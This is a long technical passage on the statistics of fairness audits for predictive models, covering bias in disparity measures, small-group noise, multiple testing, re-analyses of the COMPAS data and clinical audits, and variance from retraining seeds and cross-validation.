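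The resulting rates are estimates. If a test's real false-alarm rate is 5%, a simulation with 1,000 samples estimates it with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. With 100 samples, the standard error is 2.2 points.

### Summaries that overstate disparity

Auditors who compare many groups often summarize the results in one number, such as the gap between the best and the worst group. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) studied six such summaries and found that all six overstated the true disparity on average. The six included measures used in fairness software from Microsoft, IBM and LinkedIn.

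These summaries are too high on average because they ignore direction. Suppose a model has the same error rate for two groups, but the first group's rate comes out 5 points higher in one sample and 5 points lower in the next. The signed gaps average zero, but a summary that ignores the sign is 5 points both times. Noise can only raise such a summary when the true disparity is zero. If the groups do differ, noise can raise or lower it in a single sample, but its average across samples is still too high.

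For the variance, which measures how widely the groups' rates spread around their average, the overstatement has a simple formula:

average observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error.

Suppose each of the clinic's 48 subgroups has 100 patients who turned up and a true false positive rate of 30%. The squared standard error is 0.3 × 0.7/100 = 0.0021, so the observed rates have a standard deviation of about √0.0021, or 4.6 percentage points, even though the true rates are identical. The highest and lowest of the 48 observed rates will be about 20 points apart on average.

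This also distorts comparisons. Lum and colleagues give the example of an auditor checking a spam filter across 15 age groups and 40 languages. Suppose the filter's accuracy is 90% for everyone and the audit sample contains 5,000 people, spread evenly. In the sample, accuracy will then differ by roughly 6 points between the best and worst age groups, and by roughly 12 between the best and worst languages. The auditor would wrongly conclude that the filter's accuracy varies more by language than by age.

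A correction based on the formula subtracts the average squared standard error from the observed variance and replaces a negative result with zero. Cochran introduced this estimator in 1954 for a different purpose. In simulations by Lum and colleagues, it removed the overstatement.

Confidence intervals need a further correction. The usual way to get one is the bootstrap, but the observed rates already contain sampling noise, and resampling adds a second layer of about the same size. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract both layers. For a group of n people with an error rate of p, they subtract

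2p(1 − p)/n − p(1 − p)/n²

instead of p(1 − p)/n. They tested this "double correction" on 5,000 simulated people in 100 groups. The table shows how often a 95% interval contained the true variance, over 1,000 simulated audits.

| Simulated model | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% accuracy in every group, groups of 50 | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| 80% accuracy in every group, groups of 10 to 90 | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
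| Accuracy from 10% to 90%, groups of 50 | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Accuracy from 10% to 90%, groups of 10 to 90 | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

With an ordinary bootstrap interval, an auditor would have found a disparity in a perfectly fair model every time. The double-corrected interval wrongly excluded zero in less than 1% of audits. Auditors normally allow a 5% false alarm rate, so this stricter interval probably misses some small disparities.

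The choice of interval can also change the conclusion on real data. Lum and colleagues trained a model on the Adult income data and compared its true positive rate (the share of high earners it correctly identified) across racial groups and across age groups. In both comparisons, the uncorrected interval for the disparity excluded zero, while the double-corrected interval included zero. The smallest of the eight age groups made up 0.1% of the test data, or about 15 people.

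### The area between two curves

Education researchers often compare groups with a measure called ABROCA. Suppose a model scores students on how likely they are to drop out, and the college helps those who score above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more of the students who will drop out, but it also flags more of those who won't. A ROC curve plots the share of dropouts flagged against the share of other students flagged, for every possible cut-off. ABROCA is the area between two groups' curves. It can't be negative, so even a model that is equally accurate for both groups will almost always have a positive ABROCA in a sample.

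Borchers's 2025 paper, *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, simulated how large these chance values get when a model is equally accurate for both groups. Borchers generated 5,000 ABROCA values with groups and outcomes split evenly, and another 5,000 with both split 90 to 10. The distribution is skewed, with occasional large values that a researcher could easily mistake for bias. Borchers tried several standard distributions, but none fitted the values. The Weibull distribution, often used for skewed data, came closest, but it fitted poorly at the extremes, where the cut-off for a 5% test lies.

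Borchers therefore proposes a permutation test, which doesn't rely on any standard distribution. DiCiccio and colleagues' warning about shuffling applies here too. If one group drops out more often than the other, shuffling group labels across all students can give a wrong estimate of how much ABROCA varies by chance. Shuffling the labels separately among students who dropped out and those who didn't would preserve each group's dropout rate.

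The test also needs a lot of data. Its power depends on how much the groups' AUCs differ. AUC, the area under a single group's curve, is the probability that the model scores a random student who dropped out higher than one who didn't. With 1,000 students split evenly between two groups, the test reached 80% power only when the AUCs differed by 0.1 or more, for example 0.8 against 0.7. For a difference of 0.05, power stayed well below 80% even with 2,000 students. Uneven groups or outcomes make differences even harder to detect. Borchers concludes that bias assessments in education tend to be underpowered at the usual sample sizes.

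### Equal errors that look unequal

Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2026), in *Beyond “Biased or Not”*, simulated the plain comparison of error rates that most audits in education use. They generated true outcomes for two groups, then flipped each outcome with the same probability to get the model's predictions, so the model's true error rate was the same in both groups. They ran each combination of group size, error rate and share of positive outcomes 100 times.

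In one setting, the smaller group had 10 of the 1,000 students, 30% of each group had the outcome, and the error rate was 10%. The middle 90% of the gaps in false positive rates ran from −11.5 to +18.8 percentage points. A researcher who reported only one of these gaps could have claimed bias against either group.

The range is so wide because only seven of the ten students count towards the false positive rate. The other three had the outcome. The model usually flags none, one (14%) or two (29%) of the seven wrongly, and rarely more. Since the rate in the large group is about 10%, the gap is usually close to −10, +4 or +19 points. A measured gap of zero is practically impossible, even though the true gap is zero.

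AUC was even less reliable. When only 10% of students had the outcome, a group of ten contained one such student, so the group's AUC depended entirely on where that student ranked among the other nine. Although the true AUC was 0.6 in both groups, the observed difference ranged from −0.56 to +0.40.

Choi and colleagues note that some published studies of algorithmic bias use ten as the minimum group size. They also cite a study of 72 students, 18 of them Hispanic, in which Zhang and colleagues (2022) described a model as "somewhat" better for Hispanic students (AUC 0.81) than for white students (AUC 0.80).

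### How well the tests keep their limits

A test with a fixed false-alarm rate should prevent such conclusions. Their designers have checked many of these tests by simulation, with mostly good results except in some small samples.

Cherian and Candès used simulations to check their method for certifying that a model's error for a group is within a tolerance. The method should issue a false certificate in at most 10% of audits. In their hardest setting, the model's true error was just above the tolerance for every group, so any certificate was false. In 200 simulated audits at each sample size, the method issued at least one false certificate in 14.5% of audits with 100 or 200 cases, 17% with 400, 12.5% with 800 and 9.5% with 1,600. The standard error of these figures is about 2 points, so chance doesn't explain the 17%. Cherian and Candès rank false certificates as the more serious kind of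 mistake.

In the other settings, most groups were further from the tolerance, and the rate of false certificates stayed at about 10% or below. Power was low in small samples. In one setting, with 100 cases, the method certified 15% of the groups it should have certified. With 1,600 cases, it certified 71% of them.

Their simultaneous bounds had a similar weakness. All the bounds should hold at once in 90% of audits, but in samples of 100 to 400 cases they did so in only 81% to 87%, depending on the setting. With 1,600 cases, they did so in 88% to 91%. In a small audit, the risk that at least one bound was wrong was therefore as high as 19%, instead of the stated 10%.

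Cherian and Candès checked flags using California census records. They treated the records held out of training as the entire population, so they knew every subgroup's true error rate, and drew 1,000 samples of each size. The false discovery rate should be at most 10%. In samples of 100, it was 4.5% for one task and lower for the other two. In those two tasks, the auditor had to estimate the comparison rate from the same sample, which their proof doesn't cover, but the false discovery rate still stayed below 10%.

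The figures are low because few groups in the census data had a true disparity close to the tolerance, the point at which false flags are most likely. The result suggests that false flags are rare in ordinary data, but it provides little evidence about the worst case.

Tang and colleagues simulated the worst case, in which every group is exactly at the tolerance. They audited 26 groups of about 38 people each and combined their tolerance test with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at the 5% level. The test flagged at least one group in 5% of 100 simulated audits, for both bell-shaped and skewed data. An ordinary t-test did so in 3% of audits with bell-shaped data and 0% with skewed data. The t-test was too cautious on the skewed data, which reduced its power. When half the groups exceeded the tolerance of 0.25 by 0.10, the t-test found 13% of them and the tolerance test found 47%.

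Tang and colleagues offer two screens with higher sensitivity for early warnings. In simulations with every group at the tolerance, the milder screen flagged at least one group in 27% of audits with bell-shaped data and 37% with skewed data. The stronger screen flagged at least one group in 90% of audits with bell-shaped data and 85% with skewed data.

The number of groups explains most of this. The stronger screen's second statistic has an 8% chance of counting for a group at the tolerance. With 26 such groups, it will count for at least one of them in

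1 − 0.92²⁶ ≈ 89%

of audits. The second statistic then measures the group's distance from zero instead of from the tolerance, so it usually leads to a flag.

When no group had any disparity, the screens raised a false alarm in 23% and 30% of audits, far above the 5% expected in large samples. Each group had only about 19 pairs of people, and the large-sample approximation is probably too rough at the tiny p-values needed to audit 26 groups. Tang and colleagues warn that an alert from a screen is not a formal finding. When an audit covers many small groups, alerts may also be of little use as warnings.

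### Searching for groups

Tools that search for groups a model serves badly have more chances to raise false alarms. Debelak simulated a model that grades essays from 1 to 4 and compared two versions of one such tool, FairTree, with an existing tool, SliceLine. Debelak tested five yes/no characteristics of the writers at once, with a Bonferroni correction. One version of FairTree shuffles group labels. The other, called a fluctuation test, adds up the model's errors along each characteristic and checks whether the running total strays too far. SliceLine flags groups whose error is high relative to a threshold set by the user.

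SliceLine never flagged anything at its default threshold, so the table uses a more sensitive one. Each cell gives the share of 1,000 samples with a flag, first when the model was fair and then when its average error differed by 0.2 marks between two equal groups.

| Essays | Fluctuation test | Permutation test | SliceLine, sensitive threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% / 11% | 4% / 6% | 94% / 95% |
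| 200 | 3% / 43% | 5% / 6% | 76% / 78% |
| 500 | 3% / 94% | 4% / 9% | 26% / 34% |
| 1,000 | 5% / 100% | 3% / 17% | 3% / 14% |

Both versions of FairTree kept the false alarm rate at about 5% or below. In small samples, SliceLine flagged fair and unfair models almost equally often, so its flags were almost no help in telling the two apart.

The permutation test is as well calibrated as the fluctuation test but far less powerful. It compares squared errors, and a shift of 0.2 marks adds only about 0.04 to a squared error that averages at least 0.25. The fluctuation test checks whether the grades are too high or too low, which makes the same shift easier to detect.

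The fluctuation test detected the disparity much more often when the disadvantaged group was larger. In samples of 500 essays with a difference of 0.25 marks, the detection rate was 32% when that group had 50 essays and 91% when it had 100.

Finding a disparity is also easier than finding its source. In another simulation, the model penalized one essay topic, and boys and girls tended to choose different topics. The fluctuation test detected a disparity in every sample but correctly traced it to the topic in only 66%. A school that relied on the test could have changed how the model grades girls or boys when the problem was how it graded one topic.

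### Planted gaps

The simulation in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* measures how often a test misses a known gap. It sets the model to correctly identify 85% of the people for whom the event happens in a large reference group, but only 70% in some smaller groups. The test detected this 15-point gap in about 9% of cases for a group of 5, 52% for a group of 30 and 95% for a group of 120. These sizes count only people for whom the event happened in the part of the data that the test used. The group of 5 had about 20 members in the whole dataset.

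The standard error of the group's rate explains these figures. It is about 4 points for a group of 120 people, 8 points for 30 people and 20 points for 5 people, which is larger than the gap.

Small groups that are flagged also look worse off than they are. With 5 people, the test raises a flag only if the model misses at least three of them, an observed gap of at least 45 points. The observed gap is therefore at least three times the true gap. Even when all of the smallest groups were counted, flagged or not, their observed gaps averaged 20 points on new data, consistent with the upward bias that Lum and colleagues describe.

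The simulation also included ten groups with no gap. Over ten runs, the test flagged them 7% of the time, which is compatible with its nominal level of 5% given so few runs. But the test did not correct for the number of groups, and in six of the ten runs it flagged at least one group with no gap.

A developer who tries to remove every observed gap will partly be correcting noise. When the researchers penalized all gaps during training, the average gap in the smallest groups fell by 9.0 points on the training data but by only 3.7 points on new data. Their method, which mainly penalizes gaps that pass a significance test, reduced the average gap by 9.8 points on the training data and 7.1 points on new data, with a similar loss of accuracy. They acknowledge that a real disparity in a small group may never pass the test, in which case their method withholds the correction that would reduce it.

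This is why they recommend calling unflagged groups "unresolved". They want auditors to report the raw gaps, confidence intervals and group sizes along with a power calculation. An auditor can collect more data on an unresolved group or combine the group with similar ones. If there are other reasons to suspect harm, they suggest examining other kinds of evidence, such as which features the model uses, how the decision procedure works and the organization's past conduct. At a clinic with five Spanish-speaking patients in some age band, reading the booking rules may well be more informative than any statistical test.

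### Intervals or p-values

Choi and colleagues recommend confidence intervals in place of p-values. They argue that minority groups are often small, so tests often come out "not significant" even when the disparity is large, and readers take this as evidence of fairness. They also argue that researchers should ask how biased a model is rather than whether it is biased, because no educational algorithm is entirely free of bias.

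The objection to a yes/no question is a good argument against testing whether a gap is exactly zero, but a weaker one against testing whether the gap exceeds a tolerance, the largest gap the auditor will accept.

The objection about small groups concerns how people read results, because an interval computed from the same few patients adds no data. But the interval presents the data more clearly. The first clinic's interval shows that a 28-point gap is compatible with the data, which readers can't tell from the p-value of 0.09 alone. Readers who disagree with the auditor's tolerance can also apply their own to the interval.

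However, intervals can be misread in the same way as p-values. Choi and colleagues write that if an interval is wide and includes zero, "we might cautiously interpret the model as fair", though with considerable uncertainty. An interval that reaches 28 points doesn't support even a cautious verdict of fairness, and the result is better described as unresolved.

An interval also has to be calibrated, meaning that a 95% interval contains the true gap 95% of the time. Many don't, as Lum and colleagues' tests show. The simulated group of ten students is another example. In 48% of samples, the model wrongly marks none of the seven students who count. The usual formula then gives this group a standard error of zero, as if its rate were known exactly. If the observed rate in the large group is 10%, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −12 to −8 points. It excludes zero, so an auditor who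 relied on it would declare a disparity in favor of the small group in almost half of all samples, even though the model is fair. The two-proportion z-test, which pools the two groups to estimate the standard error, would raise a false alarm in only about 3% of samples.

The bootstrap doesn't help here, although Choi and colleagues recommend it for groups that researchers can't enlarge. Resampling seven students who have no errors always gives an error rate of zero. Newcombe's hybrid score interval, the other method they use, works much better here. It starts from an interval for each group that keeps a sensible width even when the observed rate is zero, and for the same sample it gives a range of about −12 to 25 points.

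Auditors who report many intervals need to correct for how many they report, just as they do with tests. They can widen the intervals so that all of them hold at once, but they need a p-value for every group to limit the false discovery rate with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. Auditors can report both intervals and p-values, and if both come from the same calibrated method, the interval will exclude the tolerance exactly when the test rejects it.

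## Re-analyses of real predictions in criminal justice and medicine

A re-analysis of a published audit can show whether chance could have produced the result and whether a calibrated test would have changed the conclusion. Unlike a simulation, it can't be used to count a test's false alarms. COMPAS is a natural first case because its false positive rates prompted much of the demand for such tests.

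### Testing the original COMPAS gaps

ProPublica published the counts behind its error rates, so anyone can run the two-proportion test on them. The counts cover defendants with at least two years of later records. ProPublica treated a new arrest within two years as reoffending and a medium or high COMPAS score as "higher risk".

| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants | Gap | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
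| Scored higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 805 of 1,795 (44.8%) | 349 of 1,488 (23.5%) | 21.4 points | 12.8 |
| Scored low risk, among those who reoffended | 532 of 1,901 (28.0%) | 461 of 966 (47.7%) | −19.7 points | −10.5 |
| Reoffended, among those scored higher risk | 1,369 of 2,174 (63.0%) | 505 of 854 (59.1%) | 3.8 points | 1.96 |

The gap in false positive rates, shown in the first row, has a standard error of 1.67 points. It is almost 13 standard errors from zero, with a 95% interval of about 18 to 25 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The same is true of the gap in the second row, and of the gap in false positive rates for the separate COMPAS score for violent reoffending, where z is about 15.

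In the third row, by contrast, the gap is small enough for sampling noise to matter. This row shows the **positive predictive value**, the share of people marked as higher risk who did reoffend. The p-value is 0.0504, so the gap just misses significance at the 5% level. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, based its defense on this measure, so the argument was partly about this small gap.

ProPublica did report significance tests, but for other questions. A regression tested whether race predicted a higher score among defendants with the same age, sex, criminal history, charge and later reoffending. It did, with an estimate 6.9 standard errors from zero. A second model, of the time until a new arrest, tested whether a high score meant the same for black and white defendants. The p-value was 0.057, which ProPublica called "almost statistically significant" before concluding that the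 score did perform differently by race. An auditor who had fixed the significance level at 5% could not have drawn that conclusion. ProPublica ran the same test on the violence score and concluded that there was no significant difference, but that result is not evidence that the violence score works equally well for both groups.

Northpointe complained that ProPublica had failed to report that its comparisons of error rates were "inconclusive". ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answered that these comparisons would not help determine whether higher scores were distributed unequally. If Northpointe meant that chance could explain the gaps, the counts rule that out. The complaint is stronger as a point about interpretation. COMPAS marked a larger share of black defendants than of white defendants as higher risk, both among those who reoffended (72% against 52%) and among those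 who did not, and a significance test cannot determine how to interpret that pattern.

### What later tests added

Cherian and Candès audited combinations of race, sex and age in a version of the data with 6,781 defendants. Their paper gives the number of groups as 58 in one place and 48 in another. They flagged groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above the average, and kept the false discovery rate at 10%.

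The flags covered nearly every group of defendants under 25, and among black defendants they fell on the younger ones. ProPublica's regression had already shown an early sign of this: defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely to get a higher score as otherwise similar middle-aged defendants. A court that looked only at race would have missed the high rate of false positives among young defendants in general.

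The audit doesn't show how much of the racial gap is due to age, because it compared each group with the overall average rather than with defendants of the same age and another race. It also doesn't settle whether there is a disparity for the older black defendants it didn't flag.

Cherian and Candès also used a bound to check Northpointe's argument about predictive value. With 90% confidence, black defendants with a higher score were at least 1.87 percentage points more likely to reoffend than white defendants with a higher score. This supports the company's claim that a higher score was no less accurate for black defendants. When they searched for groups with a predictive value well below average, they flagged women, women under 25, and white women under 25. White women under 25 belong to all three groups, so the three flags may reflect the same problem. ProPublica had noticed a similar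 pattern without testing it. Of the women rated high risk, 47.5% reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men.

In 2026, Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison of predictive values with their tolerance test and got a 90% lower bound of 2.51 points on the gap. They conclude that the gap exceeds a tolerance of 1 point, at both the 90% and 95% levels, but not that it exceeds a tolerance of 3 points. They also present their bound as a stronger certificate than Cherian and Candès's.

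The bound is higher mainly because their method ignores the noise in the comparison rate, which here is the rate for white defendants. That rate is based on only 854 people and is the less certain of the two. The gap has a standard error of 1.04 points when only the noise in the black rate is counted, and 1.98 points when both are. Counting both lowers the bound to about 1.3 points at the 90% level and 0.6 at the 95% level, where there is no longer evidence of a violation of the 1-point tolerance. If the true gap were exactly 1 point, their nominal 5% test would give a false alarm about 19% of the time. Cherian and Candès avoid this problem by re-estimating the white rate in every bootstrap sample.

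Tang and colleagues report more informative results for smaller groups. They found that the predictive value for white women under 25 was at least 15.4 points below the overall average, at the 90% level, which agrees with the earlier flag. They also report a deficit of at least 12.1 points for white women over 45, but that group had only 27 members. These bounds hold for one group at a time, with no correction for the number of groups, so the result for the older women is only a reason to collect more data.

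All these bounds assume that the data are right. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had built its two-year file incorrectly, dropping non-reoffenders whom it could not follow for two years but keeping reoffenders who had been scored equally late. This error raised the reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. It distorted predictive values but changed the false positive rate little, because that rate depends only on people who did not reoffend. ProPublica's counts exactly reproduce Tang and colleagues' bound of 2.51 points, so the bound uses the faulty file.

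### What a significant gap leaves open

The gap in false positive rates was real, but that did not settle whether COMPAS was unfair. One reason is arithmetic. If p is the share of a group that reoffends, PPV is the positive predictive value and TPR is the true positive rate (the share of reoffenders marked as higher risk), then

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

In ProPublica's data, p was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If COMPAS had matched its overall predictive value of 61% and true positive rate of 63% in both groups, the formula would give false positive rates of about 42% and 26%, a gap of 16 points. Closing that gap would require making either the predictive values or the true positive rates unequal. An auditor who tests all three measures on enough data will therefore find a significant disparity in at least one, unless the groups reoffend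 at the same rate or the model makes no errors.

A gap can also appear when a model applies one threshold to everyone and estimates every risk correctly. Suppose each patient at the clinic has either a 60% or a 20% chance of missing an appointment, and the model marks everyone with a 60% chance. It marks half of the Spanish-speaking patients but only a fifth of the English-speaking ones.

| Out of 1,000 patients in each group | Spanish-speaking | English-speaking |
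|---|---|---|
| Marked | 500 | 200 |
| Marked but turned up | 200 | 80 |
| Not marked and turned up | 400 | 640 |
| False positive rate | 33% | 11% |

The gap is 22 points, with a z of almost 10, even though the model treats any two patients with the same risk alike. The gap is still harmful, because Spanish-speaking patients who turn up end up in double-booked slots three times as often. They may miss more appointments because the clinic sends its reminders only in English. If so, the remedy would be to translate the reminders, which can't be inferred from the test.

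ProPublica had two answers to the objection about reoffending rates. The first was its regression, in which black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants with similar records and reoffending rates to get a higher score. This is better evidence than the raw gap, but a regression can adjust only for the variables it includes. COMPAS draws on a questionnaire, and the remaining difference could come from answers that ProPublica's model left out. That would not settle whether those answers are a fair basis for a risk score.

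The second answer was the likelihood ratio, the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. It was 1.61 for black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants, and ProPublica argued that this measure is independent of how often each group reoffends. But in the clinic example the ratios are 2.3 and 3.9, even though a mark means a 60% risk in both groups. In ProPublica's own counts, 59% of white defendants with a higher score reoffended, compared with 63% of black defendants with a higher score, yet ProPublica wrote that its ratios meant the white defendants were more likely to reoffend.

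The outcome may also be wrong, partly because it records arrests rather than offenses. If police arrest black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, the records overstate black people's reoffending relative to white people's, and some predictions about black people count as correct only because of the policing. ProPublica also matched people to criminal records by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75% of the 400 cases it checked, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points.

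In medicine, *KAISEN* cites a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that gave black patients lower risk scores than equally ill white patients. The algorithm used the cost of care to represent the need for care, and black patients had received less care. An audit that compared its predictions with actual costs could have found no disparity, however many patients it included.

Errors in group labels can also distort the measured gap. ProPublica used the racial categories recorded by the sheriff's office. If a tenth of the people in each of two recorded groups belonged to the other, and these mistakes were unrelated to the model's errors, a true gap of 20 points would appear as 16. A larger sample would make the auditor more certain of the 16-point figure without correcting it.

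### Small groups in clinical audits

*KAISEN* audits a risk model across many patient groups at once. It simulates 12,000 patients for each of 16 diseases and compares the model's predictions along 15 characteristics, such as income, insurance, race and housing, and along three combinations of characteristics. Because the patients are synthetic, the results provide no evidence about disparities in real hospitals, but the sample sizes are like those an auditor might face.

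This produced 78 groups, with a median of 308 patients per group in the test data and a minimum of 30. For each disease and characteristic, the researchers took the largest gap between any two groups in either the true or the false positive rate. They tested this gap by shuffling group labels separately among patients who had the outcome and those who did not, which avoids the error that DiCiccio and colleagues warned about. They then applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

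Ten of the 15 characteristics showed a significant disparity in all 16 diseases. Three did so in 11 or 12 diseases, and two, age and sex, in none. The size of the gap was a poor guide to which ones would be significant:

| Characteristic | Groups | Average largest gap | Patients with the outcome in the smallest group | Diseases with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighborhood deprivation | 5 | 54 points | 7 | 16 of 16 |
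| Race | 5 | 27 points | 9 | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 2 | 19 points | 123 | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 4 | 11 points | 30 | 0 of 16 |
| Disability | 2 | 10 points | 112 | 16 of 16 |
| Sex | 2 | 3 points | 149 | 0 of 16 |

The gap for age was slightly larger than the one for disability but was never significant. Age has four groups, so its gap is the largest of six pairwise differences, and the smallest group contained only about 30 patients with the outcome. Chance can easily produce an 11-point gap here. *KAISEN* rightly says that the result does not show that the model is free of age bias.

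The gaps were largest for combinations of attributes. For race and insurance together, the average gap was 70 percentage points across 14 groups. But the smallest of these groups had only about three patients with the outcome, and with three patients the true positive rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. An audit that ranked disparities by size would have put these gaps at the top, but the researchers had not planned a test for the combinations and don't present the gaps as findings.

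*KAISEN* also calculates a "minimum detectable" gap for each characteristic, and describes 12 of the 15 as underpowered because the observed gap was smaller than this minimum. These minimums can't be the test's real limits, because the test detected smaller gaps for seven characteristics. For disability, the stated minimum is 17 points, but the test detected a 10-point gap in every disease. The formula counts only patients with the outcome in the smallest group, but the test can also detect gaps between larger groups or in false positive rates, for which there are more patients.

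Another part of the pipeline tries to determine whether a disparity arose because the model relied on misleading stand-ins for a patient's circumstances or because the recorded outcomes were wrong. It classified all 144 controlled cases correctly. However, auditors of real models rarely have a complete list of stand-ins, and when the researchers gave the pipeline the wrong list, it recognized none of the 48 cases in which the model was at fault and gave no warning of a problem.

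The choice of test can also change the verdict in audits that use real hospital records. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) predicted readmission within 30 days using records of patients with diabetes from 130 American hospitals. The test data contained 19,938 hospital stays, but a comparison within a dataset that large can still depend on few people. The models flagged about 10% of the stays. One racial gap was significant by a z-test, with an adjusted p-value of 0.030, but exact tests gave values between 0.062 and 0.093.

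### Retraining as a second source of chance

The tests described so far treat the model as fixed and estimate how the gap would vary with a different sample of people. But training also involves chance. A developer usually starts from random settings and feeds in the data in a random order, both controlled by a number called the **seed**. Two developers who use the same data and code but different seeds get different models.

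In Zhang and Chu's hospital data, a new seed changed 8.0% of the decisions. If the model still flagged 10% of the stays, about four in ten of the flagged stays would be different.

Gaps between groups can also vary between training runs. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech recognition model six times on the same 460 hours of recordings with different random seeds. On a test set similar to the training data, the six versions had word error rates within 0.04 percentage points of each other. On recordings from a wider range of speakers, the error rate for black speakers, the worst-served group, varied by 4.68 points. An ordinary bootstrap interval for a single version was only 1.76 points wide.

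The seeds therefore produced a range 2.7 times as wide as the interval an audit would normally report. This comparison probably understates the difference, because a 95% interval spans almost four standard errors, while the range of six random draws from a bell curve averages only about 2.5 standard deviations. Measured in standard deviations, the variation between seeds was about four times the sampling error.

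When Ginjala and colleagues enlarged their test set of accented speech from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the bootstrap interval for the ratio between the worst and best groups became nine times narrower, but the variation between seeds hardly changed. More varied training data helped somewhat. With 460 hours of training recordings, the seed usually mattered more than a design choice they used for comparison, but with 960 hours it mattered less on most measures. They used only six seeds, so their estimates of this variation are rough.

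*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) found a similar pattern in data about people. The researchers trained many models on small subsets of several datasets and evaluated each one on the full population, which removed sampling noise from the evaluation. For many datasets, the gap in selection rates varied considerably more between models than accuracy did. A company may therefore be able to find a less discriminatory model by retraining. But if it retrains 50 times and keeps the model with the smallest gap in the audit sample, that gap will look smaller than it is, and the company would need fresh data to measure it.

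Some steps in building a model are less sensitive to the random seed. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) used 20 seeds to rerun a procedure that corrects a model's outputs, and the group error rates barely changed. The largest shift, half a percentage point, occurred in a group of 778 people. The seed had little effect because the procedure chose which group to adjust based on the number of people in each group.

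The ordinary test is enough for a claim about the particular model the clinic uses, because only that model's gap affects its patients. A claim that a training method produces biased models, or a forecast about a model that the clinic retrains every month, must also account for how the gap varies between retrained models.

Suppose the bigger clinic's gap has a sampling standard error of 3.75 points, and retraining would shift the true gap with a standard deviation of 3 points. For a claim about the training method, the combined standard error with a single model is roughly

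√(3.75² + 3²) ≈ 4.8 points.

Averaging over ten retrained models would reduce this to about 3.9 points. It could never fall below 3.75, because all ten models would be tested on the same patients.

Even without retraining, the same model can give different answers on different hardware, because computers round numbers differently. Zhang and Chu ran a language model on 204,204 records using two graphics processors. Switching to a faster, less precise calculation mode changed 41 decisions on one processor and 39 on the other, often about different people. None of these changes altered an audit verdict under the planned tests.

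Compressing a larger model to make it cheaper to run had more effect. The compressed version selected 54% of people instead of 45%, and its gap between men and women in selection rates fell from 5.7 to 4.2 points. It therefore passed an audit with a 5-point limit that the original had failed. But whenever a change like this reversed a pass or fail, the limit already lay inside the sampling interval for the gap. The change would therefore not have overturned any firm verdict from an auditor who declared a violation only when the whole interval was above the limit.

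### Tests across cross-validation folds

Some researchers try to account for both kinds of chance with **cross-validation**. They divide the data into equal parts, called folds, train a model on all but one fold, test it on the remaining fold, and repeat until each fold has been the test set once.

In *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, Joshi (2025) used 250 folds of data on people released from prison in Georgia. This gave 250 error rates each for white and black people, and Joshi used a t-test, a close relative of the z-test, to compare the two groups. Joshi reports highly significant violations of almost every definition of fairness for four types of model.

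Joshi's paper gives the dataset's size as 250,000 records, but its tables add up to 25,750, or 103 people per fold. The National Institute of Justice (NIJ), which released the dataset, describes roughly 26,000 people, and the American Statistical Association's *NIJ Recidivism Challenge Dataset* gives the exact number as 25,835.

The test statistics Joshi reports are far too large for so few people. A random forest model predicted no reoffending for a larger share of white people than black people, a gap of 6.4 percentage points, and Joshi reports a t of 112 for this difference. A standard two-proportion test on the paper's counts gives a z of about 10.

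Averaging over folds can't explain the difference. A fold of 103 people has about 44 white and 59 black members, so sampling noise alone would make each group's rate vary by 6 or 7 points from one fold to the next. Over 250 folds, the average gap would then have a standard error of about 0.6 points and a t of about 11. Joshi's figures imply variation that would fit test sets of around 11,000 people, as if the study had used 250 random splits in which the same people appeared repeatedly.

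This doesn't change the verdict for the largest gaps, since a z of 10 is also overwhelming evidence, but it matters for the small ones. Joshi calls a gap of 0.1 points in false positive rates statistically significant, but the ordinary standard error for a dataset of this size is about half a point. The paper also reports "reverse discrimination" against white people in the random forest, based on a 1.2-point gap in predictive value with a t of 14, but by an ordinary calculation that gap is less than two standard errors from zero.

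Even a correctly computed t-test across folds can raise too many false alarms. *Position* (2026), a paper about inflated claims in machine learning, credits Demšar with showing this in 2006. The usual explanation, given for example in *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), is that the training sets overlap, so the folds are not independent repetitions. With 250 folds, any two models share more than 99% of their training data. If some unusual records push one model towards a larger gap, they push nearly all the others the same way, and the variation between folds won't reveal their effect.

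A common remedy is the **Nadeau-Bengio correction**. The ordinary formula for the variance of an average over J test results is s²/J, where s² is the variance between the results. The correction replaces it with

s² × (1/J + test size/training size).

The second term doesn't shrink as the researcher adds splits. *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot* (2026), a study of brain scans, repeated 10-fold cross-validation 20 times with new random divisions. The ordinary formula treats the 200 results as independent, and the correction makes the standard error 4.8 times as large. If the corrected figure is right, an uncorrected test at the 5% level would raise a false alarm about two times in three when no real difference exists.

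O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, show that overlap is only part of the explanation. They separate the variance due to the sample of people from the variance due to the random division into folds, which they call split noise. With a given amount of training data, every way of splitting has the same sampling variance. A single round of ordinary cross-validation already has almost no split noise, because it uses each person equally often. The main part of its variance doesn't depend on the number of folds.

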